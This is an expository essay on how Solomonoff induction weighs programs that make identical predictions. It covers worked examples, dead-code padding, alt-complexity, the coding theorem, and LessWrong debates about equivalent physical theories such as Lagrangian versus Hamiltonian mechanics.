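# How Universal Induction Weighs Hypotheses That Predict the Same Observations

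## How universal induction assigns weight to programs

Universal induction, or Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical theory of how to predict the next item in a sequence from the items so far. It treats every computer program that could have printed the sequence as a possible explanation, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts by averaging over all of them. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), and some researchers in machine learning and philosophy have since treated it as an ideal of inductive reasoning that no real computer can fully reach. It uses a stream of observations encoded as bits, a computer that can run any program, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence.

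Many different programs print the same stream. For example, one short program prints 010101… forever, and a slightly longer one prints the same bits while also computing the digits of π in memory, without ever printing them. Someone who sees only the output can never tell which program is running. Does the shorter program deserve more belief, and if so, how much more? Physical theories that describe something no instrument could register raise the same problem, since a program for such a theory computes a great deal that it never prints.

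### The machine and its programs

Programs in this theory run on an idealised computer, the monotone Turing machine. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, define it as a machine with a read-only input tape and a write-only output tape, which each move in one direction only, and a work tape that moves both ways. The input tape holds the program. The machine cannot erase a bit it has printed, so the output can only grow, and a program need never stop. Whatever a program computes without printing, such as the digits of π above, stays on the work tape.

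A universal machine $U$ can imitate every other machine of this kind. If $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ is a list of all of them and $I(i)$ is a code for the number $i$, then

$$U(I(i)\,p) = T_i(p)$$

for every program $p$. The codes have to mark their own ends, because otherwise $U$ could not tell where the description of the machine stops and the program for it starts. Leon Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, describes a scheme that does this. To write a five-bit description $d$, one puts 1110101 in front of it: three ones and a zero announce a three-digit number, 101 is five in binary, and the next five bits are $d$. The price is seven extra bits.

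Codes of this sort are prefix-free, which means that no code in the set is the beginning of another. The numbers $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is the length of code $p$ in bits, therefore add up to at most one (Kraft's inequality), so they can serve as probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest prefix-free program that prints $x$ and halts. Similarly, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the probability distribution $\mu$.

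### The Solomonoff prior

Now let fair coin flips supply the bits on the input tape of $U$. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine then prints a string beginning with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

The star means that the output may continue after $x$. The sum includes only minimal programs. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines a minimal program as the bits that the machine has read when it writes the last bit of $x$. Without this restriction, the sum would count each program repeatedly, with different irrelevant bits added to the end. The weight does not depend on running time or memory, whereas Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior also penalizes running time.

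Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the same formula from a different starting point. They assume only that some program of at most $\ell$ bits governs the observations, and treat all $2^\ell$ strings of $\ell$ bits as equally likely. A program $p$ of length $|p|$ can be padded to $\ell$ bits in $2^{\ell-|p|}$ ways, so its padded versions make up a fraction $2^{-|p|}$ of all the strings. Shorter programs therefore get more weight because they leave more bits free, even though the argument doesn't assume a preference for simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter take this as a justification of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is more sceptical, because one can replace the fair coin with many other computable distributions over input bits and still get the same set of priors, but without the simple relation between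 a program's weight and its length.

$M$ is a semimeasure, meaning that $M(x0)+M(x1)$ can be less than $M(x)$. Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, so they contribute to $M(x)$ but not to $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$.

Solomonoff's 1964 paper offered four models of induction. One assigned prior probabilities according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print a sequence. Solomonoff noted that the paper contained few rigorous results, and Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, gave the approach a rigorous basis in 1970 and 1971. The 1970 paper, which Levin wrote with Alexander Zvonkin, also contains a second construction, the universal mixture. This is a weighted average, with all weights positive, of all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below (the "lower semicomputable" ones). Wood and colleagues later proved that the universal mixture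 yields exactly the same set of priors as Solomonoff's construction.

### A machine with five programs

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a machine far too small to be universal. This one accepts five programs.

| Program | Code | What it does | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | prints 010101… | 1/4 |
| B | 0100 | prints 010101… and computes the digits of π on the work tape | 1/16 |
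| C | 10 | prints 000000… | 1/4 |
| D | 110 | prints 011011… | 1/8 |
| E | 111 | copies all further input bits to the output | 1/8 |

Inputs that begin with 0101 or 011 make the machine print nothing. They have a total probability of 3/16, so the probabilities of a first 0 and a first 1 add up to only 13/16. Program E copies random input, so it behaves like a fair coin. To print a particular string of $n$ bits, it needs $n$ more bits of input, so its weight for that string falls to $2^{-3-n}$.

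Write $m$ for the prior of this little machine, and suppose the first two observations are 01. That rules out C. Programs A, B and D all print 01, and E does so if the next two input bits happen to be 01:

$$m(01) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{32} = \tfrac{15}{32}$$

Counting padded strings gives the same answer. Of the 32 five-bit inputs, 8 begin with the code of A, 2 with that of B and 4 with that of D, and one more is 11101, making 15 in total. The string 010 also rules out D, so $m(010) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} = \tfrac{21}{64}$. The probability that the third bit is a 0 is then $\tfrac{21}{64} \div \tfrac{15}{32} = 0.7$.

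Behind this ratio stands Bayes' rule. If $w(p)$ is the prior weight of a program and $p(x)$ the probability it assigns to the observations $x$, its weight afterwards is

$$w(p \mid x) = \frac{w(p)\,p(x)}{m(x)}$$

The next table follows the five weights as the bits 0101 come in.

| Bits seen | A | B | C | D | E | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
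| 01 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.25 |
| 010 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.25 |
| 0101 | 0.780 | 0.195 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.25 |

C and D disappear as soon as they get a bit wrong. E survives every observation but loses ground, because it gave each bit only an even chance. A and B rise together, and the last column never moves. It cannot move, because A and B assign the same probability to every string, so that $p(x)$ cancels:

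$$\frac{w(B \mid x)}{w(A \mid x)} = \frac{w(B)\,B(x)}{w(A)\,A(x)} = \frac{w(B)}{w(A)}$$

### Class weight and within-class weight

Two programs are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probabilities to every possible sequence of observations. All the programs that are equivalent to one another form an equivalence class. The class weight is the sum of its members' prior weights, here $\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac5{16}$. A member's within-class weight is its share of that sum, here 4/5 for A and 1/5 for B.

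Only the total weight of a class affects predictions. If B had all 5/16 of that weight and A had none, the machine would still assign probability 0.7 to the third bit being 0.

A class can have a large weight because it contains one short program or because it contains many long ones. Together, 1,024 programs that are each ten bits longer than a program $p$ have the same weight as $p$. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that the shortest program dominates the sum for $M(x)$, and for finite strings on prefix-free machines, a theorem shows that the shortest program determines the total weight up to a constant factor. Lang thinks this relation probably fails for whole hypotheses about a sequence. He uses class weight as his prior over hypotheses, and he notes that a hypothesis may get a lot of weight from exponentially many long descriptions, with no guarantee that a short one exists. He mentions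 the free choice of a coordinate system as a possible example.

### What the theory guarantees

The central property of $M$ is dominance. For every lower semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$ and every string $x$,

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

So $M$ gives every string, however long, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\nu$ gives it, and the fraction depends only on how complex $\nu$ is. This holds because $M$ is an average that includes $\nu$, and the other terms cannot be negative.

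Convergence follows from dominance. If a computable distribution $\mu$ generates the observations, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}_\mu \sum_{b\in\{0,1\}} \big(M(b \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(b \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \le K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the observations before time $t$, $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ for the average over what $\mu$ might produce, and $O(1)$ for a constant. The left side adds up the squared errors of all predictions, forever, and it is finite. For a source of 1,000 bits the total expected error is at most about 693 plus the constant. The errors therefore have to shrink towards zero.

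The five-program machine shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the true sequence is 010101…, and define the error at each step as one minus the probability the machine gives the correct bit. The errors are 0.25, 0.375, 0.3, 0.024, and smaller amounts after that, for a total of about 0.97. Each error is at most minus the natural logarithm of the correct bit's probability, and those logarithmic terms add up to $\ln(16/5)$, or about 1.16. This bound depends only on the combined class weight of A and B, which is 5/16, and not on the four-to-one split between them. Lang proves the general result that the class weight of the true source determines the bound on the total error.

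All of these quantities depend on the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem limits how much: for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV}$$

The constant is roughly the length of a translator, a program that lets one machine run the other's code. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that every string has a complexity of one bit on some universal machine, but they regard such machines as contrived. They would consider only "natural" machines, those for which a short translator exists on an agreed reference machine. They admit that nobody has agreed on a reference machine and that picking the most natural one would be circular. Sterkenburg considers the problem more serious, because the difference in complexity can be arbitrarily large if the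 machine is chosen after the string, and even two machines chosen in advance will disagree forever on some sequences.

Within-class weights depend on the machine more than predictions do. Take a second version of the small machine that requires every bit of the five codes twice, so that A becomes 0000 and B becomes 00110000. After the observations 0101, the class of A and B holds 0.986 of the total weight on the new machine and 0.976 on the old one, and the gap closes as more bits arrive. Inside the class, A now outweighs B by sixteen to one instead of four to one, and no number of further bits will bring those two ratios together. Doubling the code also squares the weight of every program, so class weights depend on the machine too when all hypotheses are compared at once. Lang credits Cole Wyeth with a general argument that no constant factor bounds the change. Data eventually correct a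 lopsided class weight, at least among classes that make different predictions, but they can't correct a program's lopsided share within its class.

### Why nobody can compute it

$M$ is uncomputable, but a computer can approximate it from below. The procedure runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds $2^{-|p|}$ to its estimate whenever it finds a new minimal program $p$ that prints a string beginning with $x$. The estimate rises towards $M(x)$ and never exceeds it, but no one knows at any stage how large the remaining gap is. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, therefore classes $M$ as enumerable but not finitely computable.

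Predictions are harder still to approximate, because each one is a ratio of two such numbers, and the estimate of a ratio can move up or down. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure can approximate the predictions from below. If one could, a program could write ones until the estimated probability of another one passes one half, then write a zero, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would give less than one half to the correct bit infinitely often, which contradicts its convergence to correct predictions on computable sequences.

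A simpler construction, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, works against any predictor that a computer can evaluate exactly. It builds a sequence by choosing, at every step, a bit to which the predictor assigns probability at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, so every computable approximation of $M$ fails on some computable sequence.

Calculating the weight of an equivalence class also requires knowing which programs belong to it. Lang points out that there seems to be no algorithm that checks whether two arbitrary programs define the same distribution, so he doubts that a computer can approximate class weights even from below. The formula for $M(x)$ avoids this problem because it adds up programs one at a time. But anyone who wants to say how much belief a particular picture of the hidden world receives has to group programs into classes,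 and will usually have to argue from specific programs with known lengths.

### Whether the shares are beliefs

It is easy to confuse three questions about A and B: how much their class weighs, how they share that weight, and whether the shares are beliefs about the world. Observations change the weight of the class, and over time they overwhelm the prior. Once a machine is chosen, the lengths of the codes determine the shares. The literature is divided on the philosophical question of whether the shares count as beliefs.

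Rathmanner and Hutter treat hypotheses, models and environments as the same thing for the purposes of Bayesian learning. They say a complete hypothesis specifies a probability distribution over observations, but need not describe a mechanism that produces them. On this view, A and B are one hypothesis written in two ways. Their class has a probability, but the four-to-one split between them is an artifact of the notation. The doubled codes above support this reading, since changing only how programs are written moved the split to sixteen to one.

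A discussion under Lang's post covers the same point with a different example, in which a source flips a coin once at the start and then behaves as either source 0 or source 1. One prior gives a third of the weight to this source and a third each to sources 0 and 1. Another gives half to source 0 and half to source 1. The two priors make the same predictions on every sequence. Lang held that they still differ, and at first he called the difference practical. He withdrew that word after a reader objected that the coin-flipping source revises its own predictions as data come in, so no prediction ever depends on which prior is used. He still held that the priors mean different things, because a world that flips a coin is different from an agent not knowing which world it is in.

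That seems right, though incomplete, and it applies more strongly to A and B because they do different things. B computes the digits of π and A does not. Someone who thinks one of these programs is running the world has a view about whether anything computes π, and if that view has a probability, the obvious candidate is B's within-class weight. Someone who uses programs only to generate predictions has no such view and doesn't need the probability. Another participant in the discussion notes that some variants of AIXI (Hutter's model of an ideal agent that plans by universal induction), including an agent designed to seek knowledge, use the weights of individual hypotheses directly. How the prior is written may change what those agents do, which the participant suspects is a defect of the designs.

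## A program with unused code added

Program B on the small machine ran its extra code, though it never printed the digits of π. A program can also contain code that never runs, which programmers call dead code. Adding dead code doesn't change a program's output, and there are enormously many ways to add it, so every short program has a huge number of longer equivalents. In *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Lucius Bushnaq asked whether short programs therefore gain twice, once through the weight $2^{-|p|}$ and again through the number of their equivalents.

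His example is a video of a whirlpool, encoded as bits. Suppose a program $p$ of 1,000 bits predicts one continuation of the video and a program $q$ of 2,000 bits predicts another. Adding about 1,000 bits of dead code to $p$ gives nearly $2^{1000}$ programs of 2,000 bits that all predict what $p$ predicts, while only $q$ predicts the other continuation. The prediction of $p$ therefore seems to have an advantage of about $2^{1000}$ to 1, even without extra weight for short programs.

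### What the variants weigh

The variants are numerous, but each one weighs very little. The machine needs some bits, say $g$ of them, to tell it where the dead code starts and stops. A variant with 1,000 bits of dead code is then $2000+g$ bits long, and the $2^{1000}$ variants have a combined weight of

$$2^{1000}\times 2^{-(2000+g)} = 2^{-1000}\times 2^{-g}$$

Since $p$ alone weighs $2^{-1000}$, adding the variants multiplies the total weight by $1+2^{-g}$. One reply to Bushnaq gave this calculation and described the change as not huge. With $g=10$, the variants add about a tenth of a percent. Lang's scheme for marking lengths needs 21 extra bits for a block of 1,000 bits, so the variants add less than one part in two million.

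Dead code of every other length adds little more. Suppose that a marker of $h$ bits announces a block of dead code, and that each block states its own length, so that no block is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers $2^{-|d|}$ for all possible blocks $d$ add up to at most one. The web notes *algo info theory* prove the inequality with a picture. Each codeword corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that codeword, an interval of length $2^{-|d|}$. The intervals of a prefix-free code cannot overlap, so their lengths add up to at most one. All variants of $p$ with one block therefore weigh at most $2^{-h}$ times as much as $p$. If the language allows several blocks in a row, the whole class weighs at most

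$$2^{-|p|}\,(1+2^{-h}+2^{-2h}+\dots) = \frac{2^{-|p|}}{1-2^{-h}}$$

which is no more than double the weight of $p$, even with a marker of a single bit.

The same multiplier applies to $q$, because any dead code that can be added to $p$ can also be added to $q$. The class of $p$ is therefore $2^{1000}$ times as heavy as the class of $q$, whether or not we count the versions with dead code.

The multipliers are exactly equal only if dead code can go in just one place. Suppose the language allows it at 1,000 places in $p$ and 2,000 places in $q$, with a ten-bit marker each time. The multipliers are then at most about 2.7 and 7.1, and if both reach those limits, the advantage of $p$ shrinks from $2^{1000}$ to about $2^{998.6}$. Longer programs therefore gain some weight from dead code, but far less than they lose by being longer.

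Bits after the end of $p$ need no marker and change nothing. Once a monotone machine has entered the loop that prints the predicted sequence, it never reads further input. Lang describes such bits as never reached. The probability that the input begins with $p$ and then one particular block of 1,000 bits is $2^{-2000}$. Summed over all $2^{1000}$ possible blocks, the probability is $2^{-1000}$, which is the weight $p$ already had.

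All this applies to unused code with arbitrary content. A single variant, with one particular block of 1,000 bits, weighs only $2^{-2000-g}$. Someone who reads within-class weights as beliefs would therefore give a probability of about $2^{-g}$ to there being a block of unused code of that length, and next to nothing to any particular text in it. Every bit of hidden content that a hypothesis specifies lowers its weight, as with the code for π in program B. If the hypothesis leaves the content open, only the marker lowers its weight.

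### Equal weight up to a cutoff

Bushnaq also asked what would happen if the prior did not favour short programs. He considered one that gives the same weight to every program up to $10^{90}$ bytes long and falls exponentially only beyond that. He suspected that it would behave almost exactly like Solomonoff's, and a short counting argument supports this.

Rathmanner and Hutter's count of padded programs also works here, except that the delimiter takes up $g$ of the free bits. With a cutoff of $N$ bits, $2^{N-|p|-g}$ variants of $p$ are exactly $N$ bits long. Including shorter programs roughly doubles both this number and the total, so the class of $p$ gets a share of at least about $2^{-|p|-g}$. The same calculation for $q$ gives $2^{-|q|-g}$, and the ratio between the two is $2^{|q|-|p|}$, as under Solomonoff's prior. For example, if $|p|=3$, $|q|=5$, $g=1$ and $N=10$, there are 64 ten-bit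 variants of $p$ and 16 of $q$, a ratio of $2^2$. Lang's scheme needs a delimiter of 605 bits for a block of nearly $10^{90}$ bytes, but this doesn't change the ratio because it reduces both shares by the same factor.

Bushnaq and the critic who raised the "wash" objection were partly talking about different priors. Bushnaq replied, correctly, that $q$ has $2^{1000}$ times fewer variants below the cutoff, and the critic answered, also correctly, that Solomonoff's prior has no cutoff. With a cutoff, $q$ uses 1,000 more of the available bits, which leaves fewer ways to fill the rest. Without one, dead code can be any length, and the shorter program's advantage comes from the weights of the individual programs. Simplicity counts once in both cases. It would count twice only if one added up the variants as if they all weighed the same and then also multiplied the total by $2^{-|p|}$.

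Bushnaq was looking for a connection with neural networks. According to one theory, they prefer simple functions because more parameter settings implement them. He concluded that the exponential decline is almost built into the setup, and he thought this mattered because people have argued so much about whether putting it into the prior is justified.

### How much of Occam's razor this justifies

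One reply argued more generally that any probability distribution over programs must fall at least exponentially with length, because the number of programs with at most $n$ bits grows exponentially with $n$ and probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Solomonoff's prior therefore penalizes length about as little as possible. The reply extended the argument to programs without padding, whose number also grows exponentially because every finite string has a different shortest program, at most slightly longer than the string itself.

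The argument is correct about averages, but it doesn't determine the weight of any particular program. A prior can give half its weight to one program of a million bits and spread the other half over the rest. It can also give no weight to any program shorter than a million bits. The argument doesn't depend on simplicity either. However we order the programs in a list, their weights must shrink towards zero along it, because infinitely many positive numbers can't have a finite sum otherwise.

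The count with a cutoff achieves more because it compares two particular classes. But the comparison depends on the assumption that all strings of code deserve equal weight, and Sterkenburg's doubt about the fair coin applies to that assumption. He proved the theorem behind this doubt in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), where he infers that whatever depends on the uniform measure is an artifact of one way of writing the definition.

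If the input bits come from a biased coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.9, a program of 1,000 ones has a weight of about $2^{-152}$ and a program of 1,000 zeros about $2^{-3322}$, so length alone no longer determines the weight. Allowing arbitrary dead code still barely lowers the total weight, because the probabilities of all possible 1,000-bit blocks add up to one whatever the bias. The rule that unspecified content barely lowers the weight is therefore more robust than the rule that each bit of program halves it.

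In *Why Occam's Razor*, Standish (2018) tries to avoid choosing a machine. He starts from all infinite bit strings, which he calls descriptions, and treats them as equally likely. An observer reads the beginning of a description and attaches a meaning to it. If the observer uses only the first $n$ bits, all later bits are "don't care" bits, and the descriptions with the same first $n$ bits form an equivalence class that makes up a fraction $2^{-n}$ of all descriptions. If several beginnings have the same meaning, Standish adds their fractions, and he defines complexity as minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

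This extends the count with a cutoff to infinite length. Standish uses it to explain why the world doesn't suddenly become disorderly. A description in which air molecules come together as a fire-breathing dragon would have to specify the states of some $10^{30}$ molecules, so only a minute fraction of descriptions contain such an event. He also assumes that we should expect to find ourselves in one of the universes with the greatest measure. His observer replaces the "Great Programmer" of Schmidhuber's related theory, in which a given universal machine generates all universes. But the measure then depends on how the observer assigns meanings to descriptions, as it depends on the machine in Schmidhuber's theory. An observer who used one bit to specify the dragon and $10^{30}$ bits to specify ordinary air would give the dragon the greater measure.

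Even if we accept a penalty on length, it applies to the code, not to what the code describes. Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) illustrate this with a universal prior over the whole numbers. Up to a constant factor, the prior gives every number $n$ a weight of at least $1/n^2$, but numbers of the form $2^{2^k}$ get at least $1/k^2$. For $k=10$, that number has 309 digits, yet its weight is at least a constant times $1/100$. A program for a vast hidden world can be short in the same way, and then the size of that world hardly reduces the program's weight.

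### When the number of programs does matter

Dead code can be added to any program, so it doesn't change the ratios between the weights of hypotheses. Other kinds of redundancy are more common in some programs than in others. Suppose a program lists the starting positions of 20 particles and works equally well whatever order they are in. Each of the 20! orders (about $2^{61}$) gives a different program of the same length, so together these programs have about $2^{61}$ times the weight of any one of them. A competing program of the same length that can't be reordered this way doesn't get this extra weight.

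Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed to build this into the definition of simplicity in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (2022). The usual measure for a function $f$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Soares would instead use

$$-\log_2 \sum_{p\ \text{computes}\ f} 2^{-|p|}$$

which he calls alt-complexity. Two programs of 17 bits then count as much as one of 16. The difference can reverse a prediction. If one program of 4 bits predicts a 0 and three programs of 5 bits predict a 1, with nothing else left in the running, the weights are 2/32 and 3/32. Universal induction then gives the 1 a probability of 0.6, although the shortest program predicts a 0.

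Soares argues that arbitrary choices should not make a theory more complex. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene has to put the origin somewhere and point the axes in some direction, but any other choice would have given an equally short program. As with dead code, the number of equivalent programs makes up for the extra length of each. He claims that physics supports his measure, because its laws require many such choices and work the same way whichever one makes. (He warns that his grasp of the relevant physics is tenuous.)

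That argument seems to me to overstate the difference between the two measures. A program that is free to choose any 100 bits can choose 100 zeros, which take only a few bits to write, so the shortest program doesn't pay for the whole choice either. A more general version of this point is a classical theorem. Write $Q(x)$ for the probability that a universal prefix-free machine, fed with coin flips, prints exactly the finite string $x$ and halts. This is the total weight of all programs for $x$. According to the coding theorem, there is a constant $c$ such that for every $x$

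$$-\log_2 Q(x) \;\le\; K(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 Q(x) + c$$

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) credits Leonid Levin with the theorem and points to independent work by Gregory Chaitin.

The left half holds because the shortest program is one term of the sum. For the right half, a computer keeps a rising estimate of $Q(x)$ for each $x$, as it can for $M(x)$. Whenever the estimate reaches a larger power of one half than before, say $2^{-k}$, the computer gives $x$ a new codeword of $k+1$ bits. The codewords for $x$ take up at most $Q(x)$ of the available space, and the sum of $Q(x)$ over all strings is at most one, so every codeword fits. The shortest codeword for $x$ is at most two bits longer than $-\log_2 Q(x)$. A universal machine can imitate the decoder for these codewords with a fixed number of extra bits, which are included in $c$.

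If the program with the 20 particles prints a finite string, and the number of ways to order the particles raises the total weight by much more than the constant, the theorem guarantees that a shorter program exists. Such a program could store the particles as an unordered set, which saves about 61 bits, and include a decoder. So whenever a large cluster of programs prints the same finite string, there is a single program that weighs as much as the whole cluster, to within a constant factor.

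When readers raised this, Soares accepted the theorem but kept his claim about physics. He replied that even if the constant were only 10 bits, a cluster of long programs could outweigh the shortest one by a factor of up to 1,024, and he thinks our world looks like a case with a large factor. This seems hard to check without knowing the shortest program for physics. Other readers objected that specialists have long known the idea, and Gács's lecture notes do define the weight of a function as a sum over the programs that compute it.

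The theorem fails, however, for sequences that grow as new observations arrive. Levin conjectured that $-\log_2 M(x)$ and the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$ differ by at most a constant. Péter Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983).

The codeword argument fails because a string shares its weight with its continuations. The strings of each length can have a total weight of up to one, so separate codewords for all strings of up to $n$ bits could need $n$ times the available space. The space for 010 has to lie inside the space for 01, and the computer must assign the larger piece before it has computed how much space the smaller one will need. Gács's proof treats this as a game in which one player, User, keeps requesting more memory for various items, and the other, Server, allocates it in a memory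 that can't be rewritten. Some of the space for each item has to be in one piece, because only a large unbroken piece has a short address. An item's total space corresponds to a string's total weight, and its largest piece corresponds to the string's shortest program.

The gap has no fixed maximum, but it can be shown to grow only slowly with the length of the string. Day (2009), in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, reports that Gács showed the gap exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function of the string's length for infinitely many binary strings. That function grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays in single digits for any string a physical computer could store. Day raised the bound to the order of $\log\log$ of the length, which for a string of a trillion bits is about 5 bits, or a factor of 40, leaving constants aside.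 Schmidhuber states an upper limit on the gap of about the number of bits needed to write down $-\log_2 M(x)$, plus a constant. Day concludes that the two quantities are very different. This is true in theory, since no constant covers the gap, but the effect is tiny next to a difference of 1,000 bits between two programs.

These bounds apply to strings, not to equivalence classes. The codeword argument requires a rising estimate of the total weight, and Lang doubts that a computer can produce one for a whole class. He therefore thinks the readers who corrected Soares were probably wrong about functions. The question is still open, but if he is right, the constant-factor limit that Soares accepted may not apply to hypotheses about the world.

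Cole Wyeth has suggested a way around the problem. Computable functions can be listed so that each appears exactly once, in what is called a Friedberg numbering. If a similar listing exists for the semimeasures of universal induction, which nobody in the discussion had verified, one could use it to build a universal machine that gives each hypothesis a single description. A hypothesis's weight would then depend only on the length of that description. Programs A and B would share one description, so there would be no four-to-one split between them to interpret.

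## Two formulations of the same physics

Wyeth's numbering would turn all the programs that make the same predictions into a single hypothesis. Classical mechanics has a pair of theories for which most people would welcome that. Physicists can write it in a form due to Joseph-Louis Lagrange or in one due to William Rowan Hamilton, and for ordinary mechanical systems both give the same motion. Consider a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, at a distance $q$ from its resting point. Lagrange's method starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy,

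$$L=\tfrac12 m\dot q^2-\tfrac12 kq^2$$

where a dot stands for the rate of change over time, and it leads to one equation, $m\ddot q=-kq$. Hamilton's method starts from the sum of the two energies, with the momentum $p$ in place of the velocity,

$$H=\frac{p^2}{2m}+\tfrac12 kq^2$$

and leads to two equations, $\dot q=p/m$ and $\dot p=-kq$. The first of these gives $m\ddot q=\dot p$, and the second turns that into Lagrange's equation.

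A program that predicts where the weight will be can use either method. The Lagrangian version tracks position and velocity, the Hamiltonian version tracks position and momentum, and both print the same numbers. Their lengths will probably differ a little. If the Hamiltonian program is 500 bits long and the Lagrangian one is 503, the Solomonoff prior gives the Hamiltonian program eight times the prior weight. It would be odd to conclude from this that nature is eight times as likely to be Hamiltonian as Lagrangian.

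Suppose we add 20 bits to the 500-bit program to store a record of the god Odin, who created the laws of physics and has done nothing since. The longer program prints the same numbers but has about a millionth of the weight. The prior produces this ratio in the same way as the ratio between the two formulations, even though the low weight here looks like a sensible opinion about Odin. Both ratios compare programs within a class that makes the same predictions, so no observation can change them.

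### One hypothesis or several

In 2010 the LessWrong user cousin_it argued that theories with the same predictions are one hypothesis. The argument was a response to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, that one could compare two interpretations of quantum mechanics by writing them as programs and counting the lines. Programmers often rewrite a program without changing what it does, and a series of such changes could turn a Lagrangian program into one whose variables look Hamiltonian. If a theory's complexity depended on the text of the program, rewriting the code could change the theory's probability. cousin_it proposed using the length of the shortest program that outputs the same predictions, whatever its internal structure. All formulations of a theory then have the same complexity, and claims that nobody could ever test get no prior of their own.

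Another argument comes from the definition of the real numbers. Mathematicians can define a real number as an infinite binary expansion or as a Dedekind cut, which divides the fractions into a lower and an upper set. Two physical theories might differ only in which definition they use. If at most one of them could be true, and the rest of the theory is true, then physics would determine which definition of the real numbers is correct, a conclusion nobody wants. Nor could anyone make money by betting on one formulation over the other, because no observation would settle the bet.

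But the rule that merges the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations also merges "physics as we know it" with "Odin created physics as we know it". After the first replies, cousin_it called the argument technically right but badly confused, and summarized the debate in a second post, *The Strong Occam's Razor*. The title refers to the claim that a shorter theory is more likely than a longer one even when both make the same predictions.

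A user called shokwave defended this claim with the rule of probability that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. "Odin exists and physics is as we know it" can't be more likely than "physics is as we know it". The rule holds on any machine and needs no theory of program length. However, the second statement doesn't specify whether Odin exists. On the five-program machine, it corresponds to the whole class of A and B, with a weight of 5/16, while the conjunction corresponds to B alone, with 1/16. The rule would still hold if B had almost all the weight. We therefore can't use it to decide whether physics with Odin is less likely than physics without him, since "there is no Odin" is an extra premise too. Another user, cousin_it, objected that the argument assumes a notion of truth, when the whole dispute is about what such a notion could mean.

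According to *The Strong Occam's Razor*, Yudkowsky replied that people plainly do distinguish "physics" from "God created physics", so a formal account of truth that can't distinguish them is faulty. It is fair to demand that a formalism draw this distinction, but the demand doesn't identify which differences matter in general, and people have no ordinary intuition about whether using Dedekind cuts makes such a difference.

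JGWeissman, another user, looked at what happens to equivalent formulations when physics changes. Electromagnetism can be written with fields or with potentials, and the potentials carried over to quantum mechanics much better. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that some versions of aether theory make the same predictions as special relativity, but their absolute space and time would have made it very hard to arrive at general relativity. This gives working physicists a good reason to care about formulations, but only if the equivalence is temporary. It also doesn't reliably favor one formulation. Hamilton's form leads to the Schrödinger equation and Lagrange's to Richard Feynman's path integrals, and physicists use both. cousin_it asked what happens once physics is complete and several formulations are still left.

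The post also contains a thought experiment about a person who will suffer for fifty years in a sealed box that nobody can ever observe. Under a rival theory of physics, the victim vanishes when the box closes. Anyone who gives this theory the same credence as ordinary physics should be much less reluctant to close the box. Most people would not be reassured, so they seem to believe the strong razor already. cousin_it admitted that the argument involves inferring what is true from what we ought to do. A commenter tried to repair the argument by adding the premise that we refuse to close the box because we believe the suffering would continue. With that premise, the refusal is good evidence that people hold this belief, but it can't show that the belief is correct.

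Hal Finney proposed giving up the question. His suggestion draws on the work of Wei Dai, who had imagined infinitely many universal machines running all possible programs. An $n$-bit program runs on a fraction $2^{-n}$ of them, and we exist in the output of every program that produces our experiences, including the one with Odin. It then makes no sense to ask which program is really running. We can still act sensibly, by giving each program's outcomes a weight of $2^{-n}$ in our decisions, and Odin will hardly ever matter. The price, as cousin_it noted, is that "truth" and "degree of belief" disappear as basic concepts. The fractions also depend on which universal machine we choose, so the proposal inherits that problem in full. (One reader pointed out that the theory was probably equivalent to a duller one without the infinite universes.)

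### When a translation loses something

Two other comments in the discussion come closer to separating the cases. One distinguishes theories that agree on all observations so far from theories that provably agree in every possible configuration, and recommends applying the simplicity penalty only to the first kind. Another says that theories that imply different invisible things are different theories, even if no evidence can distinguish them.

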